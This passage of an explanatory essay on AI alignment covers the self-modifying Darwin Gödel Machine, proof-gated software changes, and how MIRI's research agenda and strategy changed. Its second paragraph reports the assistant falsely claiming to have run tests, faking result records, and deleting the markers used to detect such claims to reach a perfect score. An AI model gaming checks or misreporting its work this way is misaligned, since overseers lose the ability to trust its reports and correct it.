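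The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, also rewrites itself but uses tests instead of proofs. It is a programming assistant that uses an existing language model and can edit its own code, though not the model. It tests each new version on a set of programming problems and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

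It also found ways to cheat. The assistant sometimes claimed to have run tests on its code when it hadn't, and wrote a false record of the results. When the researchers asked it to make fewer of these false claims, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them. The researchers could see this because they had kept a record of every change. They ran the program in a closed environment, where cheating did little harm.

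The tests showed that later versions solved more of the problems in the collection, which is useful to know and which nobody could have proved in advance. They didn't show why a version scored well. A program can't game a proof in quite the same way, because a sound proof checker rejects false proofs. But it can still exploit a badly chosen statement. For example, if the statement to prove is that the program will produce no warnings, it can make that true by switching the warnings off.

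*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a practical middle course. A person, a search program or a language model proposes a change, with evidence that it meets a fixed requirement. A small, trusted program called a gate accepts the change only if the evidence is valid, so nobody has to trust the proposer. Amin thinks this is becoming realistic because language models can now write proofs as well as code, and proof-checking programs have improved.

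In Amin's main example, the system being changed is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Any change must be a conservative extension, which roughly means that it may add abilities but must leave existing ones alone. One change lets a number be used as an instruction, which normally makes no sense, so that writing 2 in front of 3 and 4 multiplies all three and gives 24. The gate accepts this change because 1 plus 2 still equals 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof exists that old results would stay the same. The system can also change the gate's requirement, but only if that change passes another gate one level up.

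This is a guarantee about real code, which MIRI's models never provided, but it is narrow. Preserving old behaviour makes sense for arithmetic. A grocery program under the same rule would have to keep placing the same orders in every case it could already handle, so it could never learn to find a cheaper meal. To let the program improve, its makers would have to say which changes to its orders are good, which again requires them to specify what they want. Nobody knows how to write such a requirement for a large neural network, where one round of training can change billions of numbers at once.

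For most software, people can accept a change after testing it and undo it if it goes wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive makes this easy. The argument about one attempt concerns changes that people can't undo. For those, a proof would be much more useful than a test if someone could find the right thing to prove. The argument gives a reason to want such proofs, but it doesn't show that they can be found.

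### How MIRI's own plans changed

MIRI soon went beyond theory alone. In 2016 it announced a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, which dealt with systems similar to those that companies were building. Its eight topics included how to make an AI notice when its training has not prepared it for a decision, how to help people supervise an AI's work, and how to stop an AI from pursuing a goal harder than anyone wants.

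To illustrate the first of these, Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. The network did suspiciously well, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy ones. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under clouds and ask how to classify such cases.

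Taylor and colleagues still wanted much stronger assurance than most of their field, such as guarantees that after a certain period a system "makes zero significant mistakes". But they expected alignment to need both theoretical and applied research, and they called a more experimental agenda by Amodei and others valuable. MIRI's researchers therefore still wanted strong assurance after turning to machine learning, which suggests that they themselves didn't think it required studying only idealised agents.

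The following year MIRI began to explore further directions, which *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) attributes to recent changes in its view of the strategic landscape. Soares described these directions in *2018 Update* (2018). MIRI's researchers were now building software to test their intuitions, and wanted engineers as well as mathematicians. One aim was to find a new basis for machine learning that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks through many small corrections.

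Soares said the old and new work both aimed at "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. As a child he was puzzled that infinity plus eight is still infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been, but by the age of 20 he had learned concepts that removed the puzzle. He thought people were still confused in this way about ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI. He also wrote that AI developers might be able to build a very powerful system without a clear understanding of these ideas, since evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything.

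In 2015 Soares expected MIRI's theory to help with any kind of AI. By 2018 MIRI thought that a powerful AI resembling the systems of the time would be too opaque to align, however much researchers improved its reliability. The theory would therefore help only if leading developers could be persuaded to build a different kind of AI. That condition is much harder for a small nonprofit to meet, because it depends on what large companies do.

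Soares also announced that MIRI would no longer publish most of its research by default. He said he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem and promised a paper, though possibly not soon. Outsiders had already found MIRI's published work hard to assess, and they now had to judge the new research mostly by the researchers' enthusiasm for it.

In 2020 MIRI reported that the new research had largely failed. A staff member later explained that Soares and Yudkowsky thought MIRI's research was progressing too slowly, given how soon they expected powerful AI, but did not think all of it had been fruitless. Another employee still considered the agent foundations work a clear success, because researchers elsewhere had adopted many of its ideas, but said a large, speculative project in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

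MIRI has since turned mainly to policy and public communication, including Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Both men think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, according to a footnote that a reader quotes in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). They would prefer people to become more intelligent first, for instance by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those more capable people. Meanwhile, governments would have to cooperate to stop anyone from building powerful AI.

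Yudkowsky and Soares still believe that there is only one attempt at aligning powerful AI. They used to conclude that researchers should develop the theory before anyone made the attempt. They no longer expect the theory in time, so they now conclude that nobody should make the attempt yet.
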